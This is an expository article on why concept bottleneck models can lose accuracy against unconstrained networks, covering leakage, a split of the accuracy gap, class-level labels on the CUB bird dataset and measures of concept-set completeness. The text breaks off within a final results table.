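# Accuracy gaps between concept bottleneck models and unconstrained neural networks

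## How a concept bottleneck model predicts, and what its accuracy gap measures

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of concepts, which are attributes people have named in advance, such as "black wings" or "curved beak", and then predicts the answer from that list alone. A user can check which concepts the model found in a photograph and correct one that is wrong. Restricting the model to a few dozen named attributes may also reduce accuracy, because an unconstrained network can use any pattern in the pixels. Researchers usually report this loss as an accuracy gap, which is the accuracy of a black-box baseline minus that of the bottleneck model, in percentage points. The baseline is a network trained straight from input to answer, with no concepts. A positive gap means that the bottleneck model is less accurate.

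Suppose a model has to name the species y of a bird from a photograph x, using a list c of k concepts. The concept predictor, g, is usually a large pretrained image network (the backbone) with a small layer on top. It turns x into k scores, perhaps 0.96 for "black wings", 0.88 for "black beak" and 0.03 for "red belly". The label predictor, f, is much smaller, often a single linear layer, and turns those scores into a species, here a crow. The whole prediction is f(g(x)). Because f receives only the scores, two photographs with the same scores get the same predicted species, however different they look.

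Task accuracy is how often the model predicts the right species, and concept accuracy is how often it predicts the individual concepts correctly. Concept accuracy can be high even when the concept predictions don't help distinguish one species from another. In the bird dataset that most of this research uses, a concept is absent roughly nine times as often as it is present, so a model that always predicted "absent" would score around 90% on concepts.

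### From attribute classifiers to concept bottlenecks

Researchers used this approach before it was called a concept bottleneck. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as gender, hair colour and eyeglasses. A final classifier then compared the outputs for two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of uncontrolled photographs, this got 83.62% of pairs right, better than any earlier method. Kumar and colleagues already suspected that the attributes missed some information, since many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe concisely. They therefore trained a second set of classifiers to detect resemblance to particular reference people, such as a mouth like a certain actor's. The two sets together reached 85.29%. The improvement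 of 1.7 points is about the size of the variation between the benchmark's test splits, so it is weak evidence of how much information the attributes had missed.

In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes for a different purpose, to recognise kinds of animal that had no pictures in the training set. Its dataset had over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, and each kind was described by 85 attributes, which took the place of the missing pictures. A classifier trained only on pictures and class names has no obvious way to recognise a kind of animal missing from its training pictures.

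End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than attribute classifiers where training pictures were plentiful. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% on the same face benchmark, nearly 14 points above the attribute classifiers. That difference is a poor measure of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses, because it also reflects several years of other progress. DeepFace learned its features from four million labelled faces, whereas the attribute classifiers used hand-designed image features and about a thousand or more labelled examples per attribute. Still, the impression of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretable concepts persisted.

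*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revisited the comparison using modern networks for both the bottleneck model and the black-box baseline. Its method resizes one layer of an ordinary network to k units and adds a training penalty that ties each unit to one concept. The paper reported accuracy competitive with the baseline. Its best bottleneck model was about two points behind at identifying bird species and slightly ahead at grading arthritis in knee x-rays.

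Later work has not settled on one answer. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes a frequent drop in accuracy relative to opaque networks and proposes a remedy. *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects a small set of concepts automatically, reports matching its teacher, an unconstrained network, on most of six image datasets and coming within two points of it on two. The teacher is weak on one of those two, so a small gap there is less impressive.

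### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues describe three training schemes that researchers still use. Each requires training examples with both a label and concept annotations, but at test time the model needs only the input. Let $L_C$ be a loss that grows as the predicted concepts differ more from the annotated ones, and let $L_Y$ be the corresponding loss for the label.

Independent training fits the two stages separately, both on annotated data:

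$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).$$

In the bird example, f learns from concept labels that are all ones and zeros. At test time it receives g's predictions instead, such as 0.96 and 0.88, including any mistakes. Zhang, Barry and Brandao cite this mismatch in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) as a reason independent training tends to give lower task accuracy, though it keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning.

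Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on the scores that g actually produces:

$$s_i = \hat g(x_i), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(s_i), y_i).$$

The label predictor f can now adjust to the concept predictor g's systematic errors. If g often misses red bellies, f learns to put less weight on the red-belly score.

Joint training fits both stages at once on a weighted sum:

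$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[\, L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \,\big].$$

Here an error in predicting the species also changes g, so the concept scores can drift towards whatever makes the species easier to predict. A larger weight λ penalises this drift more, and as λ grows very large the scheme approaches sequential training. At λ = 0 the concept loss drops out, leaving the objective of an ordinary classifier. The network still computes k numbers in the middle, but training no longer pushes the seventh, for example, to represent "black wings".

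The joint bottleneck and the black-box baseline differ only in λ, the weight on the concept loss, so a developer can shrink the accuracy gap by lowering λ until the bottleneck no longer represents the concepts. No single value of λ counts as small in every task, because the two losses have different scales in different tasks. Koh and colleagues settled on 0.01 for birds and 1 for knees. When they tried 0.01 on the knee x-rays, the scores matched the concepts so poorly that supplying the correct concept values made the predictions slightly worse.

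### Hard scores, soft scores and leakage

A hard bottleneck passes on yes-or-no concept values, while a soft one passes on continuous scores, which can carry information beyond the concept. Suppose g gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both scores correctly round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect. But f can still use the difference in scores to tell the two species apart, even though both have black wings.

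This is leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts provide. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) both describe it in terms of mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. In both papers, leakage occurs when the predicted score for a concept is more informative about the label than the true concept is, that is, when $I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$. Both also describe a second form, in which the score for one concept carries extra information about another concept.

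Parisini and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least one concept is present. They compared the scores that three models gave to the first concept. In the hard model, which was trained independently, the scores clustered near zero and one, the concept's two possible values. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with the second concept and with the label. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of the scores resembled that of the label more than that of the first concept.

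Researchers disagree about whether hard concept values prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat a hard, independently trained model as free of leakage by definition, because g is trained without any signal from the label and f receives only yes-or-no values. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had warned that leakage may persist whatever form the concept values take. The warning has some merit, because a hundred yes-or-no values can together form a pattern that identifies a species, even though each carries little information. g may have produced that pattern by recognising the species rather than by checking its wings and beak.

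Some designs deliberately let extra information through a side channel, a path from input to label that bypasses the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) motivates this by explaining that a plain bottleneck can be no more accurate than its concepts allow.

Interventions offer a partial check on this. In an intervention, a user replaces a predicted concept with its correct value at test time, and the model recomputes the label. For example, a radiologist might correct a model that has scored an image artefact as a bone spur. If the concepts are expressed as probabilities, the user sets the value to one or zero. If f takes raw, unbounded scores, Koh and colleagues substitute the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data when the concept is present, and the 5th when it is absent.

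If each score measures only the concept it is named after, correcting the scores should help. If f depends on leaked information, a correction may remove that information. Parisini and colleagues compare two models on a small synthetic dataset, both with task accuracy and concept accuracy of about 99%. When the researchers replaced every concept with its true value, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start, while the other scored 30 points lower than that predictor.

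### Splitting the gap in two

A single gap figure does not tell a developer what to fix. The concepts may be too few to identify the species, or they may suffice while the model fails to detect them. One further measurement helps to separate these cases. True-concept accuracy is the accuracy of a label predictor that gets the annotated concepts instead of predicted ones. It is best to train this predictor afresh on the annotations, because the label predictor inside a leaky model may handle true concepts badly, as the last example showed. Adding and subtracting true-concept accuracy splits the gap:

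$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(\text{black-box} - \text{true-concept})}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(\text{true-concept} - \text{bottleneck})}_{\text{detection}}$$

Suppose a black-box baseline names 90% of birds correctly, a predictor given the annotated concepts names 85%, and the bottleneck model names 80%. The gap between the baseline and the bottleneck model is 10 points. Five of those points come from missing information, because the predictor falls short of the baseline even when it has the correct concepts. The other five come mostly from detection error, because the bottleneck model has to predict the concepts from a photograph. More concepts would help with the missing information, and a better g would help with the detection error.

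The missing-information term is related to the completeness of the concept set. A concept set is complete if, once the concepts are known, the input adds nothing further about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 and gives the example of classifying reptiles with a concept list that lacks "scales". A model that does not leak cannot compensate for such an omission.

The two parts always add up to the whole gap, but their names describe them only approximately. One reason is that the label predictor f can cause some of the error. Suppose a species is marked by having exactly one of two concepts. A linear layer cannot express that rule, so true-concept accuracy is low and the error is wrongly attributed to the concepts instead of f. The remedy is to try several kinds of predictor and keep the best.

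The missing-information term can be negative. This couldn't happen if the annotators worked only from the image and every predictor were ideal, because the image would then reveal everything the concepts do. In practice, a baseline trained on few x-rays may overlook bone spurs that a radiologist's notes describe. Annotations can also contain information that is missing from the image. Under class-level annotation, every image of a species gets the same concept values, so a crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch is still labeled as having black wings. If each species has its own combination of values, those values identify the species, and a predictor given them can be right every time. With true-concept accuracy at 100%, the same 10-point gap becomes −10 for missing information and +20 for detection.

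The detection term can also be negative if leakage adds more accuracy than detection errors remove. The three cases below all have the same gap.

| Invented case | Black-box | True-concept | Bottleneck | Missing information | Detection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some information missing, some detection error | 90 | 85 | 80 | +5 | +5 | 10 |
| Annotations that identify the class | 90 | 100 | 80 | −10 | +20 | 10 |
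| Poor concepts, heavy leakage | 90 | 40 | 80 | +50 | −40 | 10 |

Something like the last row occurs on CUB, the standard bird dataset. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured true-concept accuracy using instance-level annotation, in which an annotator marks what each photograph shows. The best of three classifiers (logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees) identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. A joint bottleneck model trained on the same kind of annotation reached 58.2%, which makes the detection term about −21 points. Some of that difference may not be leakage. Only one crowd worker annotated each image, so the "true" concepts contain mistakes, and a network may use finer evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the 37.5% as a reference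 point, not a ceiling.

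## Class-level labels on the bird benchmark and why the bottleneck looks nearly free

The standard test for concept bottleneck models is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a crowdworker answered yes or no for 312 attributes, such as "black wings" or "spotted belly", and rated their certainty on a four-point scale. The lowest rating means the worker couldn't see the attribute. The dataset also marks the positions of 15 body parts, which lets researchers check whether a model's prediction about the tail depends on the part of the image that shows the tail.

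### How every crow came to have the same labels

The crowdworkers weren't birding experts, and their answers are noisy. For example, Koh and colleagues note that some workers might record a belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown. To clean the data, Koh and colleagues first took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the attribute "black wings", every crow photograph received it, and otherwise none did. They then removed every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts.

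The resulting labels are class-level, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 values. Koh and colleagues considered this approximation mostly true, except when body parts are hidden or when males and females, or young and adult birds, of a species look different. Later work on CUB has largely kept their labels.

Using these labels, they fine-tuned an Inception-v3 image network as the concept predictor and trained a single linear layer as the label predictor. Their 2020 results on the test photographs give three accuracy gaps:

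| Model | Test error (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Gap to the black-box baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 17.5 | 82.5 | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 80.1 | 2.4 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 76.0 | 6.5 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 75.7 | 6.8 |

The bottleneck has a reputation for barely reducing accuracy because the joint model trails the unconstrained network by only 2.4 points. But when Koh and colleagues gave the label predictor probabilities instead of raw scores, the joint model's error rose to 22.4% and the gap roughly doubled, to 4.9 points. They suspected that squeezing the scores into the range from zero to one made training harder. All three bottleneck models in the table predicted about 97% of the individual concepts correctly.

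The gap on CUB is small with several backbones. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained standard bottleneck models on eight of them, using photographs cropped to the bird. The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 points.

### One vector per species works as a code

An invented example with three species and four attributes shows why these results are easy to misread.

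| Species | Black wings | Black legs | Red belly | Cone-shaped beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cardinal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goldfinch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so a row identifies its species. Suppose a crow stands in long grass that hides its legs. A model that reports only visible attributes would leave out "black legs", and the benchmark would count this as a mistake because every crow has a 1 in that column. A model that recognises the crow by its head and outputs the whole crow row gets all four concepts right, and the label predictor then turns the row back into "crow". This second model is an ordinary species classifier with a lookup table attached. A user who reads "black legs" in its output learns only that it has classified the bird as a crow.

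CUB has 112 yes-or-no concepts, though eight would be enough to give each of its 200 species a different label. A model can therefore get several concepts wrong and still produce a vector that is closest to the right species.

A concept accuracy of 97% doesn't rule out the lookup table either. A classifier could identify 82.5% of birds correctly, like the black-box baseline, and then look up the concept vector of whichever species it chose. It would make concept mistakes only on the other 17.5% of photographs, and only for concepts on which the two confused species differ. If they differ on 20 of the 112 concepts on average, the concept error is 0.175 × 20/112, or 3.1%, the same as the joint model's. The 20 is an assumption, but a plausible one for birds that look alike.

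Withholding the species label from the concept predictor, the usual advantage of independent training, does not keep species information out of it here. The concept labels are constant within a species and so encode the species, which means a network that learns to predict them also learns to tell the species apart.

On CUB, class-level labels also distort the split of the gap in the way described earlier. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that replacing all predicted concepts with their class-level values reduces the error on CUB to 0%. With a true-concept accuracy of 100%, the joint model's 2.4-point gap splits into −17.5 points for missing information and +19.9 for detection. The 100% depends on values for parts that the photograph doesn't show, which someone can look up only if they already know the species.

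The same study found signs that label predictors depend on those unseen values. The researchers selected photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Following a common practice in intervention experiments, they then set a concept to zero if the annotator couldn't see it. As they intervened on more concepts, the species error rose to more than seven times its starting value. Setting the wing colour to zero marks the wing as not black, but the label predictor had learned from vectors in which every black tern has black wings, whether or not they are visible.

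The majority vote also mislabels unusual birds. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a minority have white ones, and the vote labels them all as black. A model then tends to name a white-bellied tern correctly when it wrongly predicts black underparts, and a correct prediction of white can lead to the wrong species. When the researchers skipped the vote and used each photograph's own labels, correcting concepts in random order did not reduce the error. Even when they corrected the worst predictions first, the error began to rise again after about ten concepts.

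### How far the labels differ from the photographs

These experiments show that a species code is available, but not how much of a trained model's accuracy depends on it. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to measure this. The researchers first compared the class-level label for each of the 112 concepts with the annotator's judgement of each photograph. The two agreed in about 82% of cases. Agreement rose only to about 84% when the comparison was limited to the roughly 55% of judgements that annotators were certain about, so hesitant guesses explain little of the mismatch.

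In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator recorded an attribute that the species vector marks as absent. The majority vote produces such cases when only some birds of a species have the attribute. In the rest, the species vector includes an attribute that the annotator did not record, often because the bird's pose or something in front of the bird hid it. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower agreement of 57.5% for a subset of 17 attributes. This figure covers only photographs whose species vector marks the attribute as present, which leaves out the many easy cases where both labels are "absent".

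A model that predicted exactly what the annotators recorded would score about 82% on the class-level labels, while the bottleneck models score around 95% to 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy far above 82% requires predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible. This is somewhat too strong, because part of the disagreement between the annotations and the class-level labels comes from careless annotation. In one of their examples, the annotator recorded colours for the bird's body and tail when only its head is visible. A careful observer would match the class-level labels more often than the crowdworkers did, but still couldn't see a leg behind a branch, so 97% would be hard to reach without knowing the species.

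### More accuracy than the annotated concepts provide

The 37.5% true-concept accuracy mentioned earlier comes from the same audit, and it fell further when the researchers hid all but the most certain annotations. Saralajew and colleagues then trained a joint bottleneck model with a ResNet-18 backbone, once on each kind of label. To measure how much information about the species the concept scores contain, they froze each model and fitted a new linear classifier to its scores. They repeated this after rounding the scores to yes or no.

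| Measurement on the joint model (%) | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 72.6 | 58.2 |
| New classifier on the concept scores | 69.0 | 57.2 |
| New classifier on the rounded scores | 68.5 | 52.1 |
| Concept accuracy | 94.8 | 80.2 |

Switching from class-level to instance-level labels lowered the model's task accuracy by 14.4 points, though the photographs and the list of concepts stayed the same. Some of this drop must come from noise, since instance-level labels include every crowdworker's mistakes.

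With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowered the new classifier's accuracy by only about half a point. The species information is therefore almost entirely in the pattern of yes-or-no answers, as the toy table suggests, rather than in the decimals. With instance-level labels, rounding lowered accuracy by about five points. Accuracy was still 52.1% with the model's rounded predictions, compared with 37.5% with the annotators' yes-or-no values, so the predicted concepts contain more information about the species than the annotated ones do.

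The scores trained on instance-level labels were also poor at detecting the concepts they are named after, with an AUC of 0.64. AUC is the probability that an example with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Because the model still identified the species 58% of the time, it was probably using evidence other than the named concepts.

The 37.5% is not a ceiling, and there is a more innocent explanation for part of the difference. A network that learns from thousands of noisy annotations can average out individual mistakes, so it may be more reliable than the single worker who labelled a test photograph. In the audit, joint models trained on instance-level labels agreed with the class-level labels in 84% of cases but with the instance-level labels in only 80%, which fits this explanation. However, a network that recognises the species and outputs its typical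 attributes would produce the same result.

They also examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector as well as a score. These reached 76.9% with class-level labels, but a new classifier that received only the concept scores reached 69.7%, so the vectors accounted for the other 7.2 points. The models' yes-or-no concept predictions differed from the code of the nearest species in fewer than four of the 112 concepts on average, and choosing that species gave the right answer for 70.5% of the birds.

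### Which parts of the picture affect the scores

If a score for tail colour measures tail colour, it should depend on the pixels of the tail. A year after Koh and colleagues published their results, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) raised doubts about whether concept scores work this way in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They computed saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird in both the independent and joint models. For "leg colour", none of the saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg.

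The knee x-rays gave Margeloiu and colleagues a second reason for concern. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the joint models had a root mean square error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor given the true value. The joint models must have encoded extra information about severity in their one score. Independent models did about as well as the predictor given true values, so they recommended independent training. But the x-rays have instance-level labels, whereas the class-level labels on CUB can carry species information into the concept predictor under any training scheme.

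The saliency maps were only examples, and the paper that presented them suggested that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. For each concept, Huang and colleagues located the most influential point in the photograph and measured how often a fixed-size box around it contained the right body part. In standard bottleneck models, it did so only 12% to 26% of the time, depending on the backbone. These same models had accuracy gaps of 1.6 to 3.2 points.

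Covering parts of the bird gives similar results and doesn't rely on saliency maps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out one body part at a time. Covering the part that a concept refers to changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model's prediction of tail colour stayed the same after the tail was covered. The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 against 0.095). One likely reason for the small gap on birds is that the attributes of a species always occur together in the CUB labels, so a model can predict the tail's attributes from the head.

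Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the image each concept score could use. They replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with BagNet, whose features each cover only a small square of the image, and scored each concept by its best match in any one square. They trained these models only on class-level concept labels, without species names, and again fitted a new linear classifier to the frozen scores.

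| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8 | 72 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of each input image. Restricting the features to squares of this size lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. The model could therefore predict the concepts fairly well without most of the information that had identified the species. Adding species training to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

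Not all of the 29 points came from illegitimate cues. A small square can miss cues a person would use, such as the shape of a wing or a pattern that extends over several parts. BagNet also differs from ResNet-50 in ways other than the size of its squares. The researchers didn't test every combination of design choices, and they caution that the sweep can't give an exact causal breakdown. They point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% from annotated concepts, but the match is looser than it looks because the same 33-pixel model reached only 25% when trained on instance-level labels.

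Small squares also didn't ensure that the model used the right one. With class-level training, the strongest response was near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts, 18% for body concepts and 1% for tail concepts. The model often predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. It did this less with instance-level labels, which raised the figure for body concepts to 46% and for tail concepts to only 8%, while the figure for head concepts fell to 59%.

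The researchers also blurred body parts to see whether the concept scores would fall. In the 33-pixel model, blurring the relevant part lowered a concept's score by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than blurring a random area did. Most of this effect came from the head, where the drop was 0.76, compared with 0.14 for other parts. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by just 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone checking the concept scores could not have explained the new prediction. The two models use different scales and image crops, so the results can be compared only within each model.

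Huang and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model can locate concepts better without losing accuracy. They built a bottleneck model that compares individual image regions with learned examples of bird parts, and added training penalties that keep its internal map aligned with the photograph. The right body part was inside the box 42% to 71% of the time, and the average accuracy gap over the eight backbones was practically zero. Covering the relevant part now reduced concept accuracy considerably. But the model still learned from class-level labels, and a feature deep inside an ordinary network can contain information from far outside its region, so a score that peaks on the wing can still reflect the whole bird.

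### Birds with one attribute changed

A species code should fail when a familiar bird has an attribute its species normally lacks. Bader and colleagues used an image generator to create such birds, including a blue jay with a yellow crown. Their dataset has 38,400 pictures covering 33 species and 768 combinations of species and changed attribute. An automatic filter and human checks removed pictures in which the change had failed or had altered the rest of the bird too much.

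On real photographs, an independently trained bottleneck model predicted the relevant attributes with 95.9% accuracy. On the altered birds, it detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time and still predicted the old one in about 48% of cases. The joint model detected 34.3% of the new attributes, while human volunteers identified 94%. Bader and colleagues emphasise that every bottleneck model they tested did worse than a coin toss at detecting the new attribute. This comparison is not very informative, because a model that nearly always predicts "absent" will miss almost every new attribute even if it hasn't memorised any species. The frequent predictions of the old attribute after its removal are better evidence for a species code.

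An independent model trained on instance-level labels reported the old attribute in about 26% of cases instead of 48%, but it detected even fewer of the new attributes (32.8%). General-purpose models that match images to text, such as CLIP, had similar trouble, although they had never learned from CUB's species vectors. When they had to choose among the possible values of an attribute, they picked the new one 39% to 47% of the time, while people picked it 92% of the time. Class-level labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, and image networks seem to struggle with unusual combinations of attributes in general.

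### How much of the small gap survives

The 2.4-point gap soundly measures the difference between two species classifiers trained with class-level labels, and the results on eight other backbones support it. It doesn't show that a model can identify birds almost as well from the attributes visible in a photograph. Testing that claim requires comparing a black-box baseline with a bottleneck whose concepts describe each individual photograph.

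The audit compares bottleneck models only with each other, so it gives only a rough estimate of how far they fall behind a black-box model. Its joint model reached 72.6% with class-level labels. If a black-box version of the same network were two or three points better, as in the other CUB experiments, it would reach about 75%. The joint model with instance-level labels would then be about 17 points behind, and a classifier using the annotators' own concepts about 37 points behind. The 17-point gap is probably too low because the joint model's scores contain species cues that its concepts don't express, and the 37-point gap is probably too high because a single untrained worker labelled each photograph.

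On either estimate, the bottleneck loses much more accuracy than the results with class-level labels suggest. How much of it a strict bottleneck could recover on CUB depends largely on why the annotated concepts identify so few birds. If the main cause is careless labelling, experienced birders could raise the 37.5% considerably by relabelling the same 112 attributes. If the attributes are too coarse to separate similar species, better labelling would help much less.

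## Incomplete concept sets: measuring completeness and removing concepts

Class-level labels give every species in CUB its own concept vector, so the 112 annotated concepts contain enough information to identify the species. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets for real tasks are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every attribute that a future task will need. Researchers have developed measures of completeness and have removed concepts from standard datasets to see how much accuracy a bottleneck loses.

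### What completeness means

The condition for completeness given earlier, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, compares two uncertainties about the label:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C).$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains about the species given only the concepts, and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty that remains given both the concepts and the photograph.

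A concept set is complete if it contains all the information about the label that the input does, so a complete set doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Suppose two equally common species of gull have the same concept values. Someone who knows only the concepts has one bit of uncertainty about which species a bird is. If photographs show a difference in the wingtips that no concept describes, seeing the photograph removes that bit, and the concept set is incomplete. If the two species look identical in photographs, the uncertainty remains and the set is complete, although no model can tell them apart.

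The class-level labels on CUB satisfy the condition automatically because they make H(Y | C) zero. Researchers call CUB's concept set complete in this sense.

### A score based on accuracy

Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so a common substitute compares accuracies. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for concepts found inside a trained network. They split the network into a first part that computes features and a second part, h, that turns the features into a prediction. Each concept is a direction in the space of features, and its score v(x) measures how strongly the features of an input point in that direction. A small additional network, g, tries to reconstruct the features from the concept scores alone, and the unchanged h makes a prediction from the reconstruction.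 The completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r},$$

where f is the full network and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. The numerator is the best accuracy above chance that the concept scores allow. The denominator is the full network's accuracy above chance. Subtracting chance gives useless concepts a score of 0, and dividing by the network's own performance gives concepts that match it a score of 1, however hard the task is. If a network gets 90% right on ten equally common classes and its concepts allow 70%, the score is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.75.

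In practice, Yeh and colleagues train one g, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, instead of searching all possible ones. The measured completeness can therefore be too low if a better g exists.

They also give an example in which one missing concept removes all the useful information. Each input has m yes-or-no concepts that behave like independent coin flips, and the label depends on whether an odd number of them are present. A predictor given all m concepts is always right. A predictor given all but one does no better than chance, so its completeness score is 0, even with 99 concepts out of 100. The share of concepts on a list therefore doesn't show how complete the list is. Real attributes overlap much more, and removing one usually loses far less information.

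Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, bound a concept set's incompleteness without searching for the best predictor. They define model completeness error as the smallest average difference between a network's outputs and any prediction made from its concepts. They prove that this error is at most L × RE, where RE is the error in reconstructing the network's features from the concepts and L limits how much the outputs can change when the features change. Accurate reconstruction therefore guarantees near-completeness. Poor reconstruction doesn't show that the concepts are incomplete, because they might omit every feature of the background foliage and still keep everything needed to identify the species.

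### Which concepts to add

A longer list can contain more information, but the label predictor then has more weights to learn. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), analyse this trade-off in a simplified setting. The input is a vector of d features from a pretrained network, and the true label is a linear function of those features, without noise. Each of the k concepts is a direction in feature space. After training on n examples, the expected squared error of the concept model, R_C, is related to that of a baseline that uses all the features, R_B, by

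$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_B + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon.$$

The quantity ε is the squared size of the part of the true rule that no combination of the concepts can express. If ε is zero, the concept model has the lower error, and shorter concept lists do better. If ε is positive, the disadvantage it causes grows with the number of examples.

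For instance, with 512 features, 20 concepts and 100 training examples, the formula favours the concept model as long as the concepts miss less than about 43% of the true rule, measured by squared weight. With 400 examples, the limit falls to about 17%. With 512 examples, the baseline can learn the rule exactly, so the concept model does worse if its concepts miss any part of the rule. The formula describes a model that first fits weights to all the features and then keeps only the part that lies along the concepts. A bottleneck that fits its weights directly to the concept scores could tolerate somewhat more missing information, but its advantage would also shrink as data accumulate. An incomplete concept set therefore does the most harm when training data are plentiful.

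Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest checking how much a new concept c changes the predicted distribution of labels, given the concepts C already on the list. Averaged over the data, this change equals I(Y; c | C), the information that c adds about the label Y. By this criterion, "dark colour" adds little to a list that already has a concept for each dark colour. They also suggest that a list could be built by repeatedly adding whichever concept reduces the error most. This search can fail, as in the coin-flip example, where no concept reduces the error until the last one is added.

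The criterion assumes that the model can detect the concept. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that noise in one concept's score shrinks the weight that a linear predictor gives it. The weight falls to half its correct value when the noise has the same variance as the concept. The noise also distorts the weights of the other concepts. When scores are noisy, redundant concepts can be useful because overlapping scores can compensate for a mistake in one of them.

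### Removing concepts from birds and animals

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared complete and incomplete versions of two datasets. They reduced CUB from 112 concepts to 22 by keeping seven of its 28 groups of related attributes: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with class-level labels for 85 concepts. Its incomplete version keeps only nine: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The images, classes and data splits stayed the same.

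The table gives the accuracies of a black-box baseline, a linear classifier given the true concepts, and a hard bottleneck, followed by the two parts of the gap. Each accuracy is the average of three training runs.

| Dataset | Concepts | Black-box (%) | True-concept (%) | Hard bottleneck (%) | Missing information | Detection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 69.6 | −31.4 | +30.4 | −1.0 |
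| CUB-Incomplete | 22 | 64.8 | 84.9 | 47.9 | −20.1 | +37.0 | 16.9 |
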